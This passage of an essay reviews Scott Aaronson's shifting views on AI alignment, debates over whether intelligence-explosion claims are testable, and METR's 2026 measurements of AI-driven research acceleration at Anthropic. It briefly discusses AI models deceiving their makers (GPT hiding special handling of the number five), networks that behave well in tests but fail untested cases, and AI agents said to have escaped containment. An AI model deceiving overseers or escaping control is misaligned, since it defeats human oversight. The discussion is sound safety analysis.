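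In 2008 the field was tiny. Aaronson spoke of "a few people", and a commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that there was not even a research community that adequately understood the problem. With so few people involved, the case for leaving the subject to others depended mostly on premise 1, that there was nothing useful to say yet. If that were true, even the fiftieth person in the field would be wasting her time.

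The formula also treats workers as interchangeable. Fifty philosophers might not touch the part of a subject that a complexity theorist could work on. In the abstract of his talk *AI Safety and Theoretical Computer Science*, Aaronson (2024) described progress on AI safety as "almost entirely empirical". A theorist could therefore find few people doing her kind of work even while the field was growing, and she could not judge how much she could add from the total number of people in AI safety.

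### The Doomsday Argument and Aaronson's years in AI

Defenders of the Doomsday Argument conclude that being alive now is evidence that humanity will end soon. People alive today would then be typical among all the people who will ever live, whereas they would be among a very early few if trillions were still to be born. Aaronson had read the rebuttals and kept only a mild version of the argument, which he used as a check on optimism about the future. He imagined civilizations that grow exponentially until they exhaust their planets. If a population doubles every generation and then collapses, slightly more than half of all the people who ever live belong to the last generation, so it would be normal to be born just before the end.

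Porter doubted this style of reasoning because unconscious things vastly outnumber conscious ones, so the same logic would make it extremely unlikely that anyone is conscious. Vassar thought the Doomsday Argument supported the opposite conclusion. Many more people would be born after a disaster that only set civilization back to the Middle Ages, so someone who believes the argument should expect technologies powerful enough to end humanity or transform it. In any case, the argument has little to do with whether there is useful work to do, since a likely catastrophe is a reason to look for ways to prevent it.

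Aaronson's experience of AI research is more relevant. At twelve he tried to write a program that would learn from experience, pass the Turing test and obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, but he got stuck on the part that was supposed to understand the user's question. At Cornell he learned from Bart Selman, later co-chair of the AAAI panel, and programmed robot footballers. He learned a lot about making robots pass a ball but little about intelligence. He came away thinking that AI was making exciting progress and was still nowhere near its final goal. He thought this combination was common in the history of science.

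Yudkowsky replied in the comments on the post that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. Astronomers understand how a star forms from hydrogen well enough to be fairly sure there is no clever shortcut, but nobody understood AI that well. A problem feels very hard to anyone who doesn't know how to solve it, whether the solution is five years away or a hundred. He claimed that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible even when they were five years off.

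Aaronson replied that he was offering a guess, with little positive knowledge behind it. He disputed the example of atomic energy, because physicists in the 1930s had quickly understood that a bomb was feasible but would take a whole country's industrial effort. He also thought Yudkowsky was wrong to talk of finding AI's "key", because he saw AI as more like cancer, a problem with "a million little keys" that open doors onto more little keys. William Newman, another commenter, thought AI might be much simpler. He guessed, from the number of genes that control the brain's layout, that a machine could learn about as well as a baby without being more complicated than the Unix operating system.

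Yudkowsky's point is a good objection to anyone confident that AI is distant, but it does not show that there was useful work to do. Nesov tried to fill this gap by arguing that people should prepare now, since nobody could rule out an early arrival and a mistake with the first superintelligent machine might be impossible to correct. Aaronson said he understood this but was asking how much thinking at such an early stage would help. Neither Nesov nor Yudkowsky answered him in the thread with an example of a result that early thinking had produced.

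### How Aaronson changed his mind

In *Book Review* (October 2019), Aaronson explained why he had moved closer to the rationalists, the online community around Yudkowsky's writing. He had once regarded their worries about AI as a distraction from climate change. Progress in deep learning had since persuaded him that human-level AI might arrive in his lifetime, and people concerned about AI risk had begun to publish papers with "relatively approachable problems". His former student Paul Christiano had left quantum computing to work on such problems. Aaronson also mentioned that rationalists had supported him during an online dispute and that he admired the blogger Scott Alexander.

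One reader objected that friendship and good writing are odd reasons for joining an intellectual movement. The objection is fair, and Aaronson had already said that he had learned nothing from the dispute about whether anyone would build a dangerous AI. But the approachable problems bear directly on his 2008 argument. He became interested in them while he still did not know whether AI would threaten civilization even within 500 years.

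In 2022 OpenAI invited Aaronson to spend a year on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. He asked why the company wanted a quantum computing theorist when other people knew far more about AI. In *OpenAI!*, where he announced that he was going, he asked what complexity theory could contribute to getting an AI to do what people want, and admitted that he did not know.

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that an abstract theory of AI safety would help much. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), Aaronson imagined a simulated Einstein running a thousand times faster than the original and concluded that whether anyone could build a superintelligence was an engineering question. Pinker replied that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms for particular tasks, so each kind of AI system brings its own dangers, and people will have to deal with them through different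 policies and patches, as they do with fires and falls. Only useful theoretical results could remove his doubt about an abstract theory.

A month later, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson asked whether Pinker was predicting that machines able to do everything important better than people were thousands of years away. Fourteen years earlier, Aaronson himself had guessed that human-level AI was almost that far away.

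Aaronson gave his fullest account of the change in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Filan (2023). He said that a problem can be the most important in the world and still not be ready for science. Researchers also need a clear mathematical theory or data, as an outside check on whether they are wrong. Quantum computing had a theory long before it had interesting experiments, while deep learning had plenty of data and hardly any theory. Work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, had neither for decades, and to Aaronson it had looked almost like theology. Systems such as GPT finally provided data, since researchers could try out safeguards and see which ones worked.

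He now used P versus NP as an argument for taking part. Nobody knows how far away a proof is, but theorists have solved many problems that seem to lie on any path to one. Similarly, he thought that people who cannot stop a chatbot from giving bomb-making advice have little hope of controlling a superhuman machine, so the chatbot is a reasonable place to start.

Filan objected that the frightening problems might appear only in systems clever enough to deceive their makers. Aaronson expected the ability to deceive to develop gradually, like other abilities. He said that when he asked GPT for a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently, it wrote code with a condition named "not five", which he compared to a preschooler's attempt at deceit. He agreed that the problem sounded impossible if machines instead went straight from harmless to secretly plotting. His case for starting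 work therefore depends on dangerous abilities appearing first in weak forms.

Aaronson joked that he and Yudkowsky had switched positions, since Yudkowsky had urged people into the field for decades and now thought humanity was doomed. Filan pointed out that Yudkowsky still wanted people to try. But researchers can decide that a problem is intractable because it is either too early or too late to work on it, and in 2023 Aaronson thought neither was true.

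### Turning worries into research problems

Aaronson's best-known work at OpenAI began with the worry that people would pass off machine-written text as their own. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, then choosing one at random. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, based on an October 2025 talk, he explains how to replace some of that randomness with numbers that look random but come from a secret key. The probabilities stay the same, so the writing gets no worse.

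To see why this works, suppose that a model reaches 100 points in an essay where two words are equally good, and the key determines the choice each time. Without the key, the choices look like coin flips. Someone with the key finds that all 100 match, which would happen by chance about once in 10^30 essays. (This is a simplified example with invented numbers.)

OpenAI never deployed the watermarking method, partly because it feared losing customers to a competitor. Google DeepMind uses something very similar in its Gemini models but restricts access to the detector. A student can remove the watermark by asking for the essay in French and translating it. Because of this weakness, several theorists are now working on the harder question of whether one can mark the ideas in a text as well as its words. Some of Aaronson's colleagues in alignment told him that they cared about stopping a superintelligence,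 not about term papers. He answered that the general question was whether people can make an AI's output permanently recognizable.

The second example is closer to the fear of catastrophe. An AI system might behave well in every test and still do something terrible in a situation nobody tested. Christiano turned part of this worry into a mathematical question. He imagined a neural network that takes 2n bits as input and produces n numbers, and called an output bad if all n numbers are negative. If n is 10, there are about a million possible inputs. If each number is as likely to be negative as positive, a random network gives a bad output for about a thousand of them.

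Now suppose that a network has no bad outputs. This would be an enormous coincidence unless something in the network's structure explained it. Christiano's No-Coincidence Conjecture holds that every such network has a short piece of evidence that would let a computer quickly confirm, with about 99 percent confidence, that the network is of this safe kind and not a random one. In other words, he conjectures that the problem is in NP. Such evidence would be valuable because testing every input soon becomes infeasible as n grows. For n = 100 there are about 10^60 inputs.

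Aaronson doubts the conjecture, since a network might be safe for reasons too complicated for anyone to extract. But he likes that it has an answer, and either way researchers would learn something about how far people can understand a neural network by looking inside it. He and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, have worked out for which random networks the question makes sense. In some designs, a random network gives almost the same output whatever the input, which usually makes it impossible to tell the two cases apart.

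Watermarking mattered little until machines could write fluent prose, but a theorist could have asked something like Christiano's question in 2008, before such machines existed. Aaronson had known about neural networks since graduate school. So the shortage of problems at that time may have come partly from a shortage of people looking for them, which is a drawback of advising most researchers to leave the subject to others.

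This approach has not worked for other worries. Complexity theorists have proved that a weak but honest checker can verify the claims of a much more powerful, untrusted machine by asking it the right questions. OpenAI hoped in 2022 that such theorems would help people supervise a superintelligent AI. But the theorems apply only to claims stated mathematically, and nobody knows how to state "this AI will be nice" that way. Aaronson suspects that this difficulty is most of the problem. After several years in the field, he says he still has no systematic answer to what theorists should do, only a collection of promising cases.

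### Which reasons he gave up

Aaronson no longer believes that human-level AI is centuries away. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he writes that the Singularity has already started, and that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge facing civilization while he himself was wrong. He says that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed to panic once AI agents escaped containment and solved major mathematical problems, and he thinks both have now happened. If human-level AI is near, his earlier doubts about working on distant goals no longer apply.

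He has also reversed his advice about leaving the subject to others. In the same post he urges mathematical researchers to join the dozens of colleagues who have moved into alignment. His attitude to uncertainty had changed earlier. In 2008 he worked on what seemed interesting or important because he had so little idea how to assign probabilities to world-changing events. In a 2023 comment on *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*, he called radical uncertainty a reason for "urgently doing more research".

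He still follows the rule that easier questions come first, and he still spends much of his effort looking for problems theorists can solve. The error he admits is therefore mainly about how important AI would be and how soon. His admission does not show that he could have done useful work on alignment in 2008, and in 2023 he still said he had not seen clear progress from the people who tried.

AI systems can now prove theorems, which again changes the choice of what to work on. Aaronson does not expect that anyone will ever again need him to prove one. A theorist who leaves quantum computing for alignment therefore gives up less than she would have in 2008, but machines may soon be better than she is at proving theorems about alignment too. In a May 2026 post, Aaronson suggested that the work left for human mathematicians might be choosing the questions and understanding the answers. If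 so, a theorist's most useful contribution to alignment would be to turn a vague worry into a precise question, as Christiano did.

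## Whether the claims can be tested

Aaronson thought a problem was ready for science once researchers had a clear mathematical theory or data they could use to tell when they were wrong. Other computer scientists have objected that claims about superintelligence have neither and are therefore not scientific. If they are right, the profession has no more reason to study an intelligence explosion than any other logically possible scenario.

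### The objection in 2016 and 2017

In February 2017, *Communications of the ACM* published two short articles against the singularity. One of them, *AI Dangers* (Dubhashi and Lappin, 2017), began with Kurzweil's reasoning from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Moore's law describes hardware, and physical limits will eventually end it. Applying it to intelligence assumes that machines get smarter as fast as chips get faster, which is the point in dispute.

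Devdatt Dubhashi, a computer scientist, and Shalom Lappin, who works in a department of philosophy and linguistics, accepted that deep learning had brought dramatic progress in recognising speech and images. But almost all of that progress came from supervised learning, in which people first label many examples. Each program did one narrow job, and none improved itself in the way Good had imagined. Progress also came in irregular spurts.

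They concluded that much of the argument for existential risk rests on "mere logical possibility". A superintelligent machine is logically possible, but so are many other threats. To respond sensibly to a threat, people need an estimate of how likely it is and some understanding of how it works. Scientists had these for climate change and CRISPR gene editing, but AI researchers had neither for superintelligence.

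Dubhashi and Lappin also called the probability of a singularity "exceedingly small" for the foreseeable future. This is hard to reconcile with their view that AI was too immature for a credible risk assessment, which would rule out a credible low estimate as well as a high one. Their argument supports the weaker conclusion that Bostrom had given readers no good grounds for a high estimate.

Alan Bundy (2017), an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, wrote the companion piece, *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*. He thought that believers in the singularity had a false picture of intelligence as a single scale, like IQ, on which each species has its place and machines are climbing past them. In his view there are many kinds of intelligence, and a program can become superb at chess without getting any closer to general intelligence. He worried more about people trusting stupid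 machines with jobs beyond them. Chalmers's reply, that Good's argument needs only an ability that helps to create more of itself, answers part of this, but somebody still has to say which ability that is and measure it. (Martin Smith later replied to all three authors in print.)

Etzioni complained in Phoenix in 2016 that Bostrom had presented no data. Dietterich raised a different issue when he asked what experiments could test an intelligence explosion. Data may be missing because nobody has collected any, but Dietterich wanted to know whether anyone could collect it.

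### Untestable, untested or undefined

People who call a claim unscientific may mean that it is untestable in principle, that it just hasn't been tested yet, or that its terms are too vague for anyone to say which observations would count for or against it. Dubhashi and Lappin mostly argue that the claims were untested and that the evidence in 2017 was against them. Bundy objects mainly to how the terms are defined.

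The claim that superintelligence will exist some day can fairly be called untestable in principle, because no amount of waiting could prove it wrong. If the claim includes a date, it can be checked once that date passes. The twentieth century ended without Good's ultraintelligent machine, and Vinge's outer date of 2030 is only a few years away.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky was fairly exact about how sudden an intelligence explosion would be. He predicted that capability would rise over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and that the AI could then quickly produce technology that would take people decades. If AI systems took over AI research and progress then stayed steady for ten years, his prediction would be wrong. But he also argued that progress would be uneven, because a long run of easy improvements can give way to hard ones, or hard ones to easy ones. Someone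 who accepts this can explain away almost any quiet period, which makes the prediction harder to test, though not impossible.

Predictions of danger are also hard to test because nobody should run the experiment that would settle them. The Los Alamos physicists who wondered whether an atomic test would ignite the atmosphere had the same problem, so they relied on calculation. They had measured how nuclei react and how hot gases lose energy, and they could use those measurements to predict an event nobody had seen.

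Researchers can also measure parts of an intelligence explosion, such as how much AI systems speed up AI research and how much more research each further improvement takes. These two quantities largely determine whether self-improvement keeps accelerating or fades, and measuring them is a reasonable answer to Dietterich's question. There was little to measure in 2016 because AI systems did hardly any AI research.

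### Which premises of 2017 have failed

Dubhashi and Lappin's point about labelled data has not held up, because language models learn mostly by predicting the next word in ordinary, unlabelled text. Their point about narrow tasks has failed too, since a single model now writes essays, programs and proofs. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who describes models going from adding four-digit numbers unreliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 2026. OpenAI announced that solution, for the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

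Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist who doubts that an explosion is near, accepts much of this in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He thinks AI is already superhuman in areas where a computer can check every answer, such as chess and formal proof. He adds that models still need far more training data than people do, struggle to learn from continuing experience, and fail at tasks people find easy. The programs are therefore no longer narrow in the 2017 sense, but their abilities remain very uneven, which fits Bundy's picture of many kinds of intelligence rather well.

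The claim that no algorithm works in a self-improvement loop has proved partly wrong. AI companies now use their models to build the next ones, though people still direct the work.

Moore's law is still a fact about hardware, but more computing power has improved AI more than Dubhashi and Lappin expected, so the distinction is less reassuring than it was. These failures remove several of the reasons Dubhashi and Lappin gave for calling the probability of an explosion exceedingly small. Anyone who relied on those reasons should be less confident, though none of the failures shows that an explosion is coming.

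### What theory can contribute

Computer scientists can also examine the claims with existing results. Aaronson has used one of the oldest, that all universal computers can simulate one another. A universal computer, such as a person with a pencil and unlimited paper, can run any program given enough time and memory. So a patient person could, in principle, carry out step by step any computation that a superintelligence could perform.

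One claim is that a superintelligence would be as far beyond human understanding as people are beyond that of mice. A mouse cannot follow a written program. If people have already crossed that threshold, a superintelligence might differ from them only in speed and memory, which would not necessarily make it incomprehensible.

The obvious objection is that working through the steps by hand would take too long. If a machine performs 10^15 steps a second, Koza's rough figure for the brain, a person doing one step a second would need about 32 million years to follow one second of its computation. Even then, she might not understand it. A person can multiply all the numbers in a neural network correctly without learning why the network produced its answer, like Searle's man with the rulebook.

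A weaker form of Aaronson's point still holds. People can understand a discovery without repeating it, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. A superintelligence that wanted to explain a theorem could probably do so. It might not be able to explain a political plan as well, because no short calculation shows that a plan is good. It also might not want to explain anything. The argument rebuts the claim that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible in principle, but people could still be unable to follow one in practice.

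Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. A self-improving machine therefore cannot have a general method for proving that its proposed successors will behave as intended. But it can improve without one by trying changes, measuring the results and keeping what works, as engineers do now. The theorem is thus a bigger problem for guarantees of safety than for predictions of rapid progress.

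Naam's argument about the difficulty of design assumes that a designer of capability *c* can solve design problems up to difficulty *c*, and that designing a machine of capability *m* has difficulty *m*². The best machine a designer can build then has capability √*c*. If a machine has capability 2 and its makers have capability 1, it can build a successor of capability √2, or about 1.41. That is only about 70 percent of the machine's own capability, so its attempt at self-improvement would produce a less capable machine.

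However, on this scale the makers, who have capability 1, could only have built a machine of capability 1. If they built one of capability 2, they solved a problem of difficulty 4, perhaps by spending many years on it. A machine with capability 2 and the same resources should then be able to solve a problem of difficulty 8, so its successor would have capability √8, or about 2.83, which is 41 percent higher. Later generations reach 3.36 and 3.67 and approach 4 without passing it. So if difficulty grows as the square of capability, there is no explosion, but improvement slows gradually and never reverses. A machine could in any case copy its own design, so it has no reason to build something worse.

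Naam's square law is also only an assumption. If difficulty grew in direct proportion to capability, each generation in the same example would be twice as good as the last, indefinitely. No theorem establishes which is right, and the answer depends on how capability is measured. If researchers replaced their scale of capability with its square, the same facts would fit a proportional law instead of a square law. Researchers can work out what follows from each assumption, but they have to choose between them by measurement, which first requires a meaningful scale of capability.

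### How strong the feedback has to be

The simplest way to make an explosion measurable is to define a feedback strength, *g*, as the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement produces by speeding up AI research. One unit leads to *g* more units, those lead to *g*² more, and so on. The total is

1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + …

When *g* is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − *g*). When *g* is 1 or more, it grows without limit.

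If *g* is 0.1, each unit of improvement that people make grows to 1.11 units, so self-improvement adds little. If *g* is 0.5, each unit grows to 2, and if *g* is 0.9, it grows to 10, which would be an enormous change even though the process still dies out. The table adds two cases at and above the threshold.

| Feedback strength | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
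| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 51 | none |
| 1.1 | 7.7 | about 1,280 | none |

The square law fits this model if researchers measure improvement in doublings. Doubling the designer's capability then raises the successor's by half a doubling, so *g* is 0.5 and the total improvement should be two doublings. Starting from 1, that gives 4, the ceiling in the corrected version of Naam's example.

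The cases of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 still look fairly similar after five rounds and separate only later. Someone who measures the early rounds with an error of 10 or 20 percent may be unable to tell whether a process will fade or run away.

The model also leaves out time. With *g* at 1.1, fifty rounds would be an explosion if each took an hour, but they would take a century if each took two years. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that capability can head towards infinity at a definite date only if the time needed for each round rapidly approaches zero. That condition is hard to meet, because training a model and running experiments take time. Ord also identifies growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at a definite date.

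A loop too weak to run away can still produce rapid progress, so showing that *g* is below 1 does not show that life with AI will be calm. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* reports on a technical note that uses a more elaborate model, in which a parameter above 1 also means a runaway loop. With the parameter at 0.7, the model gives 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation, without any growth in computing power.

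Another simplification is that *g* stays the same, though it could fall as researchers use up the easier ideas. According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Patel expects the opposite in the near term, because AI research, like mathematics, has results that a machine can check and many easy discoveries still to be made.

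Training data could also run short. AI systems still learn inefficiently from examples, and Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that they will probably need new methods to do better. Practice problems are easy to generate for coding and mathematics, but harder for work whose results can't be checked quickly. Adding more AI agents may not solve this. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviews experiments with many agents working in parallel and finds that extra agents finish work sooner but help much less with harder problems. He acknowledges that there are few such experiments.

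### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of progress relevant to the loop. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software and research, and then find the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They call this length the model's time horizon. The tasks have to range from trivial to very long so that one scale can cover both weak and strong models.

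METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, which *METR Time Horizons* converts to a 3.3-fold increase each year. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and published new figures as Time Horizon 1.1. The new estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, or about a 17-fold increase a year. This regularity is some evidence against the view that AI advances only in irregular spurts.

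The horizon depends heavily on how reliable a model has to be. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of only 27 minutes at 80 percent success, about the same as older models, although it did much better on long tasks at 50 percent. The Decoder also counted only 14 tasks in the important range. Fox noted in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that once models reached 12 hours, they were close to the longest tasks METR could measure, so the newest readings were the least certain.

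Readers have also inferred too much from the chart. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (Second Thoughts, 2025) criticizes the many people who took it as confirmation of AGI by about 2030. A horizon measures ability on a certain kind of task, not whether AI is speeding up AI research. It could double steadily just because people are spending more on computers.

Naam compared such benchmarks with OpenAI's report on how often its models finished real research tasks inside the company without human help. The models succeeded 86 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and 80 percent of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could reach 80 percent on tasks of about three hours. A rule of thumb based on other benchmarks implied about 11 hours for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is 44 times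 the figure from OpenAI's own research.

Naam admits that the comparison is between different tasks. Real research is also less tidy, and a task counts against the model if someone has to step in, even briefly. Still, a fully automated loop would have to complete long chains of such tasks. If a project had 20 steps and each succeeded independently 86 percent of the time, the whole project would succeed about 5 percent of the time.

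Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. They propose tracking automation directly, for example by measuring the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than staff. They also want to know whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research.

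### How much research AI does

Anthropic has published several measurements of its own. *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. The company said this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

To examine what the figure could mean, Thomas Kwa of METR, writing in a personal capacity, considers a team that can now write and test many more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Thorstad's point about processes that engineers can only partly speed up applies here. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, instant coding makes the whole job at most twice as fast. An eightfold rise in code would then mean that much of the extra code had little value. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues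 disagree with his assumptions.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, from September 2026, comes closer to the question. It rates how much Claude, the company's AI model, contributes to each piece of AI research. The share that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Naam notes that, in the same data, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work and completed none of it autonomously.

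Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, and a model might overrate work by another version of itself. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. A company could let Claude lead a quarter of its projects and still make discoveries at the same rate as before. The index is a useful measure of automation, but it can't be used to determine *g*.

Naam estimated in September that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If the threshold is 1, this puts the loop's present strength at about 0.1 to 0.2, which would turn one unit of improvement into 1.11 to 1.25 units. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data are needed. He distinguishes five types of self-improvement, from tools that help human researchers to a runaway loop, and refers readers to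 a guide by the economist Tom Cunningham for the term's many other meanings.

One of Naam's arguments, according to Noahpinion's summary, was that AI progress showed no sign yet of accelerating. Two months later, METR said it had found a sign of acceleration.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's researchers studied Anthropic using test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, internal surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

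The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the underlying report, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of about 1.7, which rose when METR included newer models that the public had not seen.

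METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, which is a smaller share of total progress. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, the increase is 0.9, and 80 percent of that is 0.72. AI would then account for 0.72 out of 1.9, or about 38 percent of current progress. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, the same calculation gives 18 to 53 percent.

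The estimate depends a good deal on the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 therefore overstates the precision, since it covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis.

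The choice of index may matter as well. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd tried to explain why Anthropic's index differs from the better-known one by the research group Epoch AI. His best guess was that Anthropic's includes more coding and more tasks in which the model acts for itself, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. He thinks coding matters more for a feedback loop. But a computer can check the answers to those tasks, which METR lists as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. Another is that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates seemed to have risen further in recent months.

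Employees gave much larger numbers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered informal polls with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to a whole company. In May, METR had similarly objected to the small sample and framing of a staff survey when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report.

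Other critics have questioned what is causing the improvement in models' abilities. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions sceptics who observe that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR's confident statement covers only the growth of training compute. Companies also use computing power for experiments and for running AI assistants, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much a clever assistant contributes and how much comes from a larger budget for running it.

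Few people can check any of this, which is the most serious weakness. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers remain very uncertain how to put it together. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He also said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say how much.

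Even a reliable doubling of a company's pace would not show how strong the feedback is. A company that works at twice its old pace for five years makes ten years' worth of progress. One whose speed doubles every year, to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times the old pace, makes 62 years' worth. After the first year, the two companies would look the same. Naam could therefore be right that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, even if METR is right that it has doubled one company's pace. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further gains in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this.

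### Which charges still hold

Critics can no longer call the prediction of an intelligence explosion untestable in principle. Someone who expects an explosion should predict that the speed-up will keep growing as models improve, even after allowing for larger budgets. Someone who expects AI research to get harder should predict that it will level off. If METR or anyone else repeats the measurement in 2027 and 2028, the result will count against one of these predictions. The objection still applies to the claim that superintelligence will exist some day, and partly to claims about how it would behave, since weaker systems may behave differently.

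Some of the claims have now been tested. The claim that AI speeds up AI research has moderate support, though the best evidence comes from one company. The claim that this process will run away remains untested, as it was when Dietterich asked about it. Etzioni's complaint needs updating because data now exist, but most scientists are not allowed to see the best of them.

The criticism that the claims are poorly defined has held up best, even where a company has written a formal threshold. Anthropic's safety policy refers to "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Early in November 2026 the company told investors that it might imminently meet this definition, according to Hyperdimensional. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the policy and her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic seemed to have met it already. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's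 Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. These people had unusually good access to the facts, so more data alone may not settle the disagreement. They also need to agree on a unit of progress and a way to separate AI's contribution from everything else, and computer scientists can work on both without believing that an intelligence explosion is coming.

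## Whether the talk distracts or misleads

Even if researchers could test every claim about superintelligence, discussing them might be a poor use of their time. One objection is that such talk takes attention from the harms AI causes now. Another is that it helps the companies that sell AI, even when the speaker means it as a warning.

### The distraction argument

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because it distracts from the risks AI already poses. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told the newspaper *El País* much the same. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch listed problems that she thought deserved the attention more, including misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) collects statements like these from the popular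 media and turns them into formal arguments, because critics had rarely done so in academic journals.

1. Attention, money and researchers' time are limited.
2. Talk about superintelligence takes some of them away from the harms AI causes now.
3. Those harms deserve them more.
4. Therefore computer scientists should talk less about superintelligence.

Premise 1 is clearly true of working hours. Someone who spends a year on the theory of self-improving machines can't spend the same year checking whether hiring software discriminates. But some engagement takes little time. A researcher who spends two days replying to Kurzweil uses about 1 percent of her working year. The argument is therefore a better objection to large research programmes than to publicly judging or correcting speculative claims.

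What researchers would otherwise have worked on also matters. Aaronson left quantum computing to work on AI alignment, so his move took nobody away from research on biased algorithms. Most of computer science has little to do with AI's present harms, and an objection based only on time spent would apply equally to research on databases. Premise 2 needs evidence that attention is being diverted from present harms in particular.

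### What headlines do to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested premise 2 on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as an existential threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

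Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would pass the usual 5 percent test by luck, so the table uses their P values adjusted for multiple tests.

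| Rating | Scale | First study to ask | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (P below 0.01) | +0.25 (P = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

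The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. Their ratings rose by 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7 percent of the range. In the first study, people who read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, whereas a distracting headline would have lowered that rating.

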